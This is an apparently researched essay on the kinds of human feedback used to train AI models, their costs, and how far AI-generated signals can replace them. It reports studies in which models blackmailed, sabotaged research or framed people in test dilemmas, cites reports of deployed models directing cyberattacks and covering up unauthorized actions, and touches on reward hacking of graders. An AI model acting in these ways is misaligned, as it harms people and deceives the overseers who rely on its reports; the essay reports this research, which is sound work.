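Six of the ten environments had a simulated body learning to move, one had a robot arm and three were driving tasks. For each kind of feedback, the researchers trained a reward model on 10,000 stretches of behaviour or 10,000 groups. They then trained a new agent using only that model's scores.

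Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally produced the best agents, although demonstrations worked best in the swimming task. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the environments, which weakens the case for treating comparisons as the default. Agents trained on some kinds of feedback matched the expert in three environments, but in others, such as swimming and a four-legged walker called Ant, the agents did much worse than those trained on the true reward.

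Descriptions did well partly because they were simulated. The software sorted situations into groups and gave each group its average true reward. A person would have to score thousands of combinations of joint angles and movements, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions would be hard to collect. A rubric criterion may be the nearest practical equivalent, since it also gives a value to a feature wherever it appears.

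The researchers then added errors to the feedback and measured how closely the reward models' scores followed the true reward. Models trained on ratings and comparisons lost the most accuracy, while those trained on descriptions lost less. Models trained on demonstrations were less accurate before the errors were added, but the errors affected them less. Moderate errors sometimes improved the final agents, especially those trained with corrections. Metz and colleagues suspect that the errors mostly affected nearly equal pairs, so the reward model learned mainly from clearer differences.

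A more accurate reward model did not reliably produce a better agent. On Humanoid, a simulated human body, agents performed nearly as well as the expert even though their reward models tracked the true reward poorly. On Ant, the reward models were accurate but the agents were mediocre. A developer who compares kinds of data only by the accuracy of their reward models could choose a kind that produces a worse agent.

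Mixing all six kinds gave uneven results. When the researchers averaged the six reward models' scores, the agent matched the best single kind on HalfCheetah, a running task, but did no better than the average single kind on a two-legged walking task. Giving more weight to the more confident reward models did not make mixing reliable. In preliminary tests, a few well-chosen kinds worked better together than all six.

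Averaging finished reward models is a crude way to combine evidence. With the formula from Jeon and colleagues, researchers can instead multiply the probabilities of the separate choices and look for a single reward function that makes all the feedback likely. *MAVRL* (2026) does this, using a separate probability formula for each kind of feedback. It reports more accurate rewards and more robust agents on a range of benchmarks, so the failures that Metz and colleagues saw may come partly from how they combined the reward models.

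### Demonstrations and comparisons from real people

OpenAI collected both kinds of data from people for one task, answering questions with a web browser. In *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), GPT-3 used a text-only browser to search, follow links, scroll and quote passages, then wrote an answer with references. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

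Contractors gave 6,209 demonstrations of using the browser to answer a question, at about 15 minutes each, or roughly 1,550 hours in total. They also made 21,548 comparisons between pairs of the models' answers, at about 10 minutes each, or roughly 3,600 hours.

GPT-3 needed the demonstrations to learn the browser's commands. The comparisons then improved its answers. Nakano and colleagues trained a reward model on about 16,000 comparisons and used it in two ways with the largest model trained on demonstrations. When they trained that model further with reinforcement learning, people preferred the new model's answers to the original's 58% of the time. When the original model instead wrote 64 answers and the reward model picked one, people preferred the chosen answer 68% of the time. Combining the two methods added little.

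People also preferred those chosen answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time. Nakano and colleagues would not expect a model that only imitates the demonstrators to exceed 50%, though they accept that it could by being more consistent than the demonstrators.

More demonstrations would also have helped. Each doubling raised the answers' score from a separate reward model by about 0.13, which corresponds to people preferring the new answers about 53% of the time. If the trend continued, matching the 58% from reinforcement learning would take about 5.6 times as many demonstrations, or roughly 7,100 extra hours of human work, whereas the comparisons used to train the reward model took about 2,700 hours. This rough estimate extends the trend well beyond the data, and it applies only once a model has enough demonstrations to use the browser at all.

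Few experiments allow even this rough comparison. Metz and colleagues gave each kind of feedback the same number of examples, and Ghosal and colleagues asked for five of each, but some kinds can take much more work per example than others. In the robot example, a skilled owner's demonstration is worth the extra time only if it takes less than four times as long as a comparison. Jeon and colleagues note that a system that chooses which kind of feedback to request could take into account the work each kind takes.

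Contractors comparing WebGPT answers could also rate how trustworthy each source was and mark how well it supported each claim. Nakano and colleagues trained on only the overall choice, merging "much better" with "better". When they had the reward model predict some of the other judgements too, its accuracy did not improve significantly.

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) ranks training methods by how much of a spoken or written judgement they preserve, from full critiques down to a single preference score. The WebGPT result is a reason to doubt that preserving more always helps. But for most of the WebGPT project, contractors had to complete the detailed parts only 10% of the time, so there may have been too little of this data to learn from.

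### Whether the lesson carries over

A kind of data can work well on the task it covers but teach a model little beyond it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic, Claude's developer, in *Teaching Claude Why*. They trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, on different examples of good behaviour. They then measured how often each copy misbehaved in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime to achieve its goals.

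| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI resists temptation in dilemmas like the test | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| An AI resists and reasons about its values | About 29 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasoning about values | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
| An AI advises people who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

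The AI does the right thing in all of these examples, but in the second row it often just ignores the opportunity to misbehave. To get the examples in the third row, the researchers told the model that wrote them to think about things like honesty and human oversight, then removed that instruction before training. The difference between 15% and 3% is evidence that a model can learn more from a record of the reasons than from a record of the right action. The reasons appeared in the visible answers, since the model's private reasoning was switched off.

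The advice examples differ more from the test. In them, a person has the dilemma and the AI only talks to that person, whereas in the test the AI acts on its own using software tools. Yet training on the advice examples worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about situations like the test.

Training on advice also carried over better to other situations. Kutasov and colleagues ran a separate automated audit covering many other kinds of misbehaviour, and the model trained on advice had the best overall result. Training on dilemmas like the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not in the audit. Anthropic's released models followed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas like the test and almost never blackmailed anyone in it, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods.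 That comparison is weaker evidence, because the two models differ in other ways.

Training on a large set of documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why) and stories about AIs behaving well also reduced the blackmail rate, from 65% to 19%. The stories were not specifically about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

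The quality of the answers may explain part of the advice result. In the last step of producing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, misbehaviour rose to 19%, almost as high as with no extra training. The rewriting could have helped by improving the reasons, other aspects of the answers, or both.

Claude also wrote the dilemmas, advice and stories, so people contributed mainly the constitution and the instructions for applying it. The experiment didn't test whether reasons written by human experts would carry over as well. It used small and medium-sized models from one company. Kutasov and colleagues saw improvements when they applied the methods to larger Claude models, but they have no systematic evidence on how the effect changes with size.

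Newer models still misbehave. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. He writes that Anthropic increasingly needs to study what happens inside its models, partly to anticipate how training will shape their alignment. These reports are consistent with the earlier results. Reasons carried over better than examples of the right action in the tests by Kutasov and colleagues, but the tests covered a limited set of situations, and Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere.

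A developer choosing between kinds of data should therefore also test the trained models on work that the data doesn't cover. For example, the developer could ask a model trained on bank reconciliations to reconcile a stock count with the company's records, where it would have different ways to force the figures to agree.

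## Which kinds can grow, and what does each cost?

A developer choosing between kinds of data also needs to know how much of each people can supply, and at what price. Suppliers rarely publish prices and researchers rarely time their annotators, so the figures below come from very different tasks. Most come from experiments described earlier, and some are totals divided by the number of units.

| Kind of data | Human time or price per unit | What can replace the person | What limits growth |
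|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness label | Almost nothing if a program checks the result | Tests, answer keys, proof checkers | Results that no program can check |
| Preference label | 3–5 seconds for two short clips, about 10 minutes for two researched answers | AI judges, users' clicks | Shrinking returns, and raters who can be fooled |
| Step label | No published time or price; PRM800K has about 11 per solution | Repeated attempts from each step, trained graders | Finding people who can recognise a faulty step |
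| Trajectory | About $0.90 for a short computer task, 15 minutes for a researched answer | Successful runs by AI agents | Consent, privacy, and tasks that agents can't yet finish |
| Decomposition | Up to about 15 minutes for each part of a book summary | Models that split tasks and do the parts | Work whose parts make sense only together |
| Rubric | No separate price; often part of a task that costs $200–$2,000 | Models working from a reference answer | Missing penalties, lenient judges, experts who disagree |

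OpenCUA's recordings cost about 90 cents each, based on an annotation bill of about $20,000 for 22,625 recordings. The tasks were short, needed no specialist and came without a verifier. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed agreed on a market price of $200 to $2,000 for one complete reinforcement learning task, meaning the instructions and a grader. A few very complex software tasks sell for $20,000. The grader probably explains much of the difference between 90 cents and the $200 to $2,000 range, because its builders have to test it repeatedly against reward hacking.

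### What labs buy

Many tasks also need an environment, such as a copy of a shopping website that an agent can use without placing real orders. Kourabi and Patel (2026) put the usual price at about $20,000 per website in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They report that OpenAI bought hundreds of these copies to develop ChatGPT Agent, which would come to several million dollars at that price. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack.

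A developer can spread that cost over many tasks. If a copy supports 200 tasks, the $20,000 website adds $100 to the cost of each, and the $300,000 one adds $1,500. A lab that wants to be the only customer pays four or five times as much.

Software engineers build the copies, and contractors from each profession supply the human data for them. According to Kourabi and Patel, the contractors design tasks, write expected solutions, specify what should earn a reward, and sometimes grade a model's attempts. One contract can therefore produce both state-based and process-based data, so it is hard to tell how much labs spend on each.

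Kourabi and Patel believe Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies and hopes competition among them will lower prices. They believe OpenAI uses fewer suppliers but spends more, and is building its own team to rely on them less. Separate research teams at Google DeepMind do their own buying, mostly for coding and computer use. Coding environments were most in demand as of January 2026. Barber and Denain's interviewees expected demand for office work environments to grow quickly, while one thought demand for mathematics might be shrinking. Mathematics tasks are easy to make, but another interviewee said what models learn from them carries over less well to other work.

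Quality control seems to limit growth more than a shortage of experts does. One founder told Barber and Denain that managing experts and checking their work is harder than finding them. A researcher worried about contractors secretly using a language model to do the work. According to AI Engineer's account of his talk, Cai says that labs spread their orders over 20 to 30 suppliers because they doubt that any one supplier can expand without getting worse.

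Suppliers describe their capacity more optimistically. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) writes that Mercor, the company he runs, has "more than five million experts" in its network. The Star's figure of 30,000 paid contractors is probably a better estimate of how many people are working.

### Does human data cost more than computing?

In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang compared the total 2024 revenue of major data-labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, with the computing cost of training leading models released that year, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. They estimated that the labelling revenue was about 3.1 times the computing cost.

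The ratio of 3.1 overstates the cost of labelling relative to computing. Zhu and Kang count only the computing for each model's final training run, leaving out earlier experiments and the cost of building data centres. If the experiments cost three times as much as the final runs, the ratio would fall to about 0.8. They also count the labelling companies' revenue from all customers, including those that trained none of these models. The revenue figures are uncertain too. Zhu and Kang quote about $870 million for Scale AI in 2024, while Kourabi and Patel put it above $1.4 billion.

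Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew by a factor of 88 between 2023 and 2024, and attribute most of this to Mercor's growth. But Mercor was still much smaller than Scale AI, so it could not have raised the industry's total that much. The figure of 88 is more likely an average of the companies' separate growth rates.

Zhu and Kang's two case studies depend on an assumed price of $100 per example. The developers of MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, spent about $500,000 on computing for reinforcement learning and used about 140,000 examples. At $100 each, having people label those examples would have cost $14 million, 28 times the computing cost, but Zhu and Kang don't establish that people did label them. For SkyRL-SQL, a small model that writes database queries, 600 examples at the same price would cost $60,000, compared with $360 for computing. Expert data could easily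 be the largest expense in a small project like this.

Newer figures for the leading labs suggest the opposite of the 2024 estimate. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A year earlier, Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year, according to a report in The Information that Barber and Denain cite.

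Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, and about 91% of it came from companies that build AI models. These figures come from a financial document that The Information obtained from Mercor; 茄子 (2026) summarised The Information's report in Chinese in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Mercor's revenue from all these AI companies was therefore about $560 million over six months, less than 6% of what Anthropic alone spent on computing and infrastructure in three months.

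The comparison is rough, since Anthropic's spending includes running its models for customers and Mercor is only one supplier. But labs would need to spend very large sums with other suppliers for human data to cost more than their computing. Cai's estimate for annotation, $10–15 billion a year per lab, is large enough that it could change that conclusion, but he doesn't explain what it covers. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with Mercor's revenue, or with the roughly $1 billion a year that Kourabi and Patel estimate for Surge.

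Chinese labs buy from the same suppliers. The six largest together spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to a Forbes report summarised in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). That averages about $83 million each.

The costs are closer when compared for a single task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, expected that a model would soon write about 500,000 tokens per attempt. At $15 per million tokens and 64 attempts, the computing for one task would cost $480 per training run, or $2,400 if the task were used five times. They argued that a lab spending that much on computing would be foolish to use a $100 task, and predicted that tasks would sell for a few thousand dollars each within about a year.

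Erdil and colleagues founded Mechanize, which sells carefully built tasks, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion. The conclusion also depends heavily on the inputs. The total falls from $2,400 to $480 with the 100,000 tokens per attempt that they reported as typical in 2025. The $15 is what customers pay for tokens, which can be well above what it costs a lab to produce them. Prices in early 2026 were $200 to $2,000, mostly still below the prediction, though the year wasn't over. The argument does explain why labs reject cheap tasks, since a faulty grader wastes the money spent on computing as well as the purchase price.

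### Which tasks are easy to check?

Some work is cheap to turn into training data because it is easy to check. The AI researcher Jason Wei proposed a rule about this, which Cai quotes. It holds that how easily AI can learn a task is "proportional" to how easily someone can check the results. Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking one solution takes seconds.
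- A developer can check many solutions at once.
- The check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

Confirming that a reconciliation ends at $51,200 meets the first three. It fails the fourth because the hurried report with the unexplained $30 also passes, and it fails the fifth because every report gets either full credit or none. The expert's rubric does better on the last two, scoring the careful report at 1 and the hurried one at 0.36, but it relies on a judge, which can make mistakes.

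"Proportional" is meant loosely here, since nobody has measured either quantity on a common scale. The rule also fits reinforcement learning better than imitation learning, because imitation can teach a task that nobody knows how to score.

Cai turns the idea into three questions for someone deciding what data to buy. Can the task be split into steps that someone can check? Do experts agree on what counts as correct? Does real work keep producing new examples that someone has already checked?

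For coding, the answer to all three questions is mostly yes. Tests can check parts of a program separately, developers largely agree on whether code works, and public projects produce new examples every day. Kourabi and Patel describe a project called SWE-rebench that automatically converts those examples into tasks. It began with 450,000 proposed changes to software on GitHub and kept those that fixed a described problem and included tests. A language model worked out how to install each project, and the system ran the tests before and after the developer's fix. A task qualified only if at least one test failed before the fix, all the failing tests passed afterwards, and nothing else broke. That left 21,336 tasks, just under 5% of the original changes. Developers wrote the fixes and tests as part of their ordinary work, so nobody had to pay them to produce training data.

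Even in coding, some judgements are hard to automate. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions can pass the same tests, though some are better engineered than others.

Law does worse on every question. A program can check that a cited case exists, or that a contract defines the terms it uses, but not whether an argument will persuade a judge. Good lawyers disagree about that, and many disputes settle before a court rules. Drafts with a senior lawyer's comments would make excellent process-based data, but they are usually confidential.

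The bank reconciliation resembles coding on the first two questions and law on the third. A reviewer can check each adjustment against an invoice or a bank entry. Accountants would agree that "miscellaneous adjustment" explains nothing, though they might disagree about whether a large company should spend an hour looking for a $30 discrepancy. Companies reconcile their accounts every month, but the records stay inside the company, and a reviewer may add only a signature. A developer could therefore build a good checker for this task fairly cheaply, but would still have to buy examples or set up exercises to produce them.

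Cai expects AI to master coding first, then search, finance, healthcare and law, with matters of taste last. This order is a forecast about markets, but his questions suggest ranking individual tasks instead of whole professions. For example, it may be easier to train AI to check the citations in a legal brief than to choose a good structure for a program.

Mathematics has the most complete checks. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. It therefore checks every line, as a human step labeler would, without anyone reading the proof. Much of the AI mathematics of 2026 relied on such checks. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, and the check doesn't show whether a valid step is useful.

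### How a few expert grades can go a long way

Mathematicians write most proofs in ordinary language, which a proof checker can't read. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (November 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a model to write and grade such proofs, starting from a limited number of expert judgements.

The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for a proof and had a model attempt them. Mathematicians then graded a sample of the attempts. They gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with small errors or missing details, and 0 to a proof with a fatal flaw.

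A second model, the grader, learned from these grades by reinforcement learning. It read a proof, described any problems it found, and gave a grade *s*. If the expert's grade was *e*, its reward was

1 − |s − e|

A grader that gave a flawed proof 0.5 instead of 0 therefore earned 0.5. But it could earn the full reward by giving the right grade for an invented reason, just as a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. The researchers also had experts rate the grader's written criticisms, and used those ratings to train a checking model to assess whether the problems existed and justified the grade. Multiplying the grader's reward by the checking model's score raised the average quality of the criticisms, as measured by the checking model, from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the grades less accurate.

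The grader's scores then served as rewards for the model that wrote the proofs. That model also had to assess its own proof, and about a quarter of its reward depended on how honest and accurate the assessment was. Claiming that a flawed proof was perfect lowered its reward, so training encouraged it to find and fix mistakes before submitting.

As the proofs improved, their flaws became harder to spot, and the grader needed new examples to learn from. At first, experts labelled these with help from the grader's criticisms. The researchers then automated the labelling. The system graded each new proof many times, and the checking model examined each criticism several times. If enough of the gradings with the lowest score passed this check, the proof received that score. If the checking model rejected every criticism, the proof received a 1. The system discarded the remaining proofs or sent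 them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely, and spot checks showed that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Using a lot of computation on each problem, it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition where the best human score was 90.

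Repeated grading works well for flaws the grader detects only some of the time. If it detects a flaw in 30% of readings, eight independent readings will all miss it about 6% of the time. But repetition doesn't help with a kind of flaw the grader never detects, because every reading gives a perfect score and the next grader is trained to accept such proofs. Someone has to keep checking a sample by hand to catch these flaws.

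The method also relies on two features of mathematics: experts mostly agree on whether a proof is valid, and a flaw is easier to confirm than to find. Both also hold for reviewing a reconciliation. The second holds only partly for a legal argument, because two lawyers may disagree about whether an alleged weakness is really a weakness.

### Models outgrow the data

As a model gets better at a task, fewer groups of attempts contain the mix of successes and failures that it learns from. If it has a chance *p* of succeeding on each of eight attempts, the chance that the group contains both is

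1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8

The chance that a group of eight attempts includes both successes and failures is 99% when the model succeeds half the time, 34% when it succeeds 95% of the time, and 8% when it succeeds 99% of the time. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested dropping a task once the success rate reaches about 70%. The model would still learn something from most groups at that rate, but a harder task could replace this one.

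A task can also gain value as the model trains. One interviewee suggested including some tasks that the model never solves at first, because training on easier ones may enable it to solve them later. Several others wanted a success rate of at least 2–3% from the start. A task with no successes may be broken, so a lab that includes one would want proof that a person has solved it.

Some kinds of data lose their usefulness sooner than others. Preference and step labels on an older model's outputs describe mistakes that a newer model may no longer make. A rubric stays useful until most attempts meet every criterion. A copied website lasts longer, because developers can write harder tasks for it. Kourabi and Patel report that labs keep these copies for later models and use the records of old attempts in other stages of training. A lab can therefore keep using a $20,000 website, whereas it may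 need to replace $20,000 worth of comparisons with each new model.

### Models outgrow their judges

As a model improves, people also judge it less reliably. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) notes that longer reasoning and longer tasks make human evaluation more expensive. Experts working near the limit of their ability may need a model's help to find errors at all. Splitting the work into smaller parts can help, but someone still has to judge the parts.

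Finished examples by experts also lose value as models improve. OpenAI's GDPval is a test of professional tasks written by people with an average of 14 years' experience, in which experts compare a model's work with a human expert's. By January 2026, according to Kourabi and Patel, they rated GPT-5.2's work as good as or better than the human's about 71% of the time. Fine-tuning such a model on ordinary expert work could make it worse.

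Suppliers can make the problem worse by how they choose tasks. Cai describes suppliers who have experts write and solve tasks, keep those where a model's answer differs from the expert's, and sell the result as a difficult benchmark. Suppose the expert is wrong on 5% of tasks and the model on 20%, their errors are independent, and they never give the same wrong answer. They disagree on 24% of tasks, and the expert is wrong in about a fifth of those. If the model's error rate falls to 2%, they disagree on 6.9% of tasks, and the expert is wrong in 72% of those, so training on the experts' answers would mostly teach the model to repeat their mistakes.

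A second expert who solves each task without seeing the first answer would catch many of these errors. This would roughly double the human work per task, and the remaining tasks are the ones that take experts longest.

### Will AI supply most of the signals?

Both limits support the view that people will soon provide only a small part of training data. Yang and colleagues describe this change in five levels. At the first, people judge every attempt. At the second, developers reuse graders built on human judgements. The third uses rewards that need no human evaluation, and at the fourth, models also create the tasks and environments. At the fifth, the model, its rewards and its tasks all improve together, though Yang and colleagues call this an idealised case.

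Much of the evidence in this field supports methods that need little new human work. DeepSeek needed no new human grades in its last two rounds. Fan and colleagues trained a good judge of steps without step labels. Rubrics that models wrote from reference answers did about as well as physicians' rubrics. SWE-rebench produces coding tasks with almost no new human work.

So far, though, spending on human data has kept growing. According to 茄子's summary, Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 was 70% higher than a year earlier and already above its total for 2025. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, so the growth reflects a lot of human work. Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company also plans to open an office in Asia next year to win customers there, including Chinese AI developers. Kourabi and Patel reported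 in January 2026 that people still wrote most rubrics and that labs focused on buying human data, but said they expected models to take on more of this work.

Revenue is weak evidence about the longer term. Labs may be buying more human data in total while relying on it less for each unit of training. Mercor forecasts that AI model companies will provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, down from 91%. It expects to sell more to other businesses, and in 2026 it bought Deeptune, which builds environments where agents practise office work. The forecast comes from material for investors, who would worry about a company that depended on a few large labs.

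ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* makes the more basic objection that language has no rules like those of chess and Go, which let a program produce unlimited games and determine who won. Text written by a model still depends on the human knowledge in that model's training data. The essay argues that people will always have to contribute where human knowledge is a large part of what a model has to learn, because the world and what people know about it keep changing.

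That argument is persuasive for questions such as what a new tax rule requires or what counts as good manners in an unfamiliar setting, but it doesn't show how much human data a developer needs. DeepSeek's grader learned its standard of a rigorous proof from mathematicians, and could then apply it to far more proofs than they could have read.

Automatic signals can also drift without anyone noticing. Yang and colleagues warn that when models, tasks and graders adapt to one another, scores can keep rising while performance on an independent test stalls or falls. Detecting this requires such a test, and labs already seem willing to pay for one. In a discussion of training data, staff at Mechanize said that labs spend more per test case on evaluations than on training tasks. A training run needs many tasks and can tolerate some bad ones, while researchers can check only a few evaluation results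 and need each one to be right.
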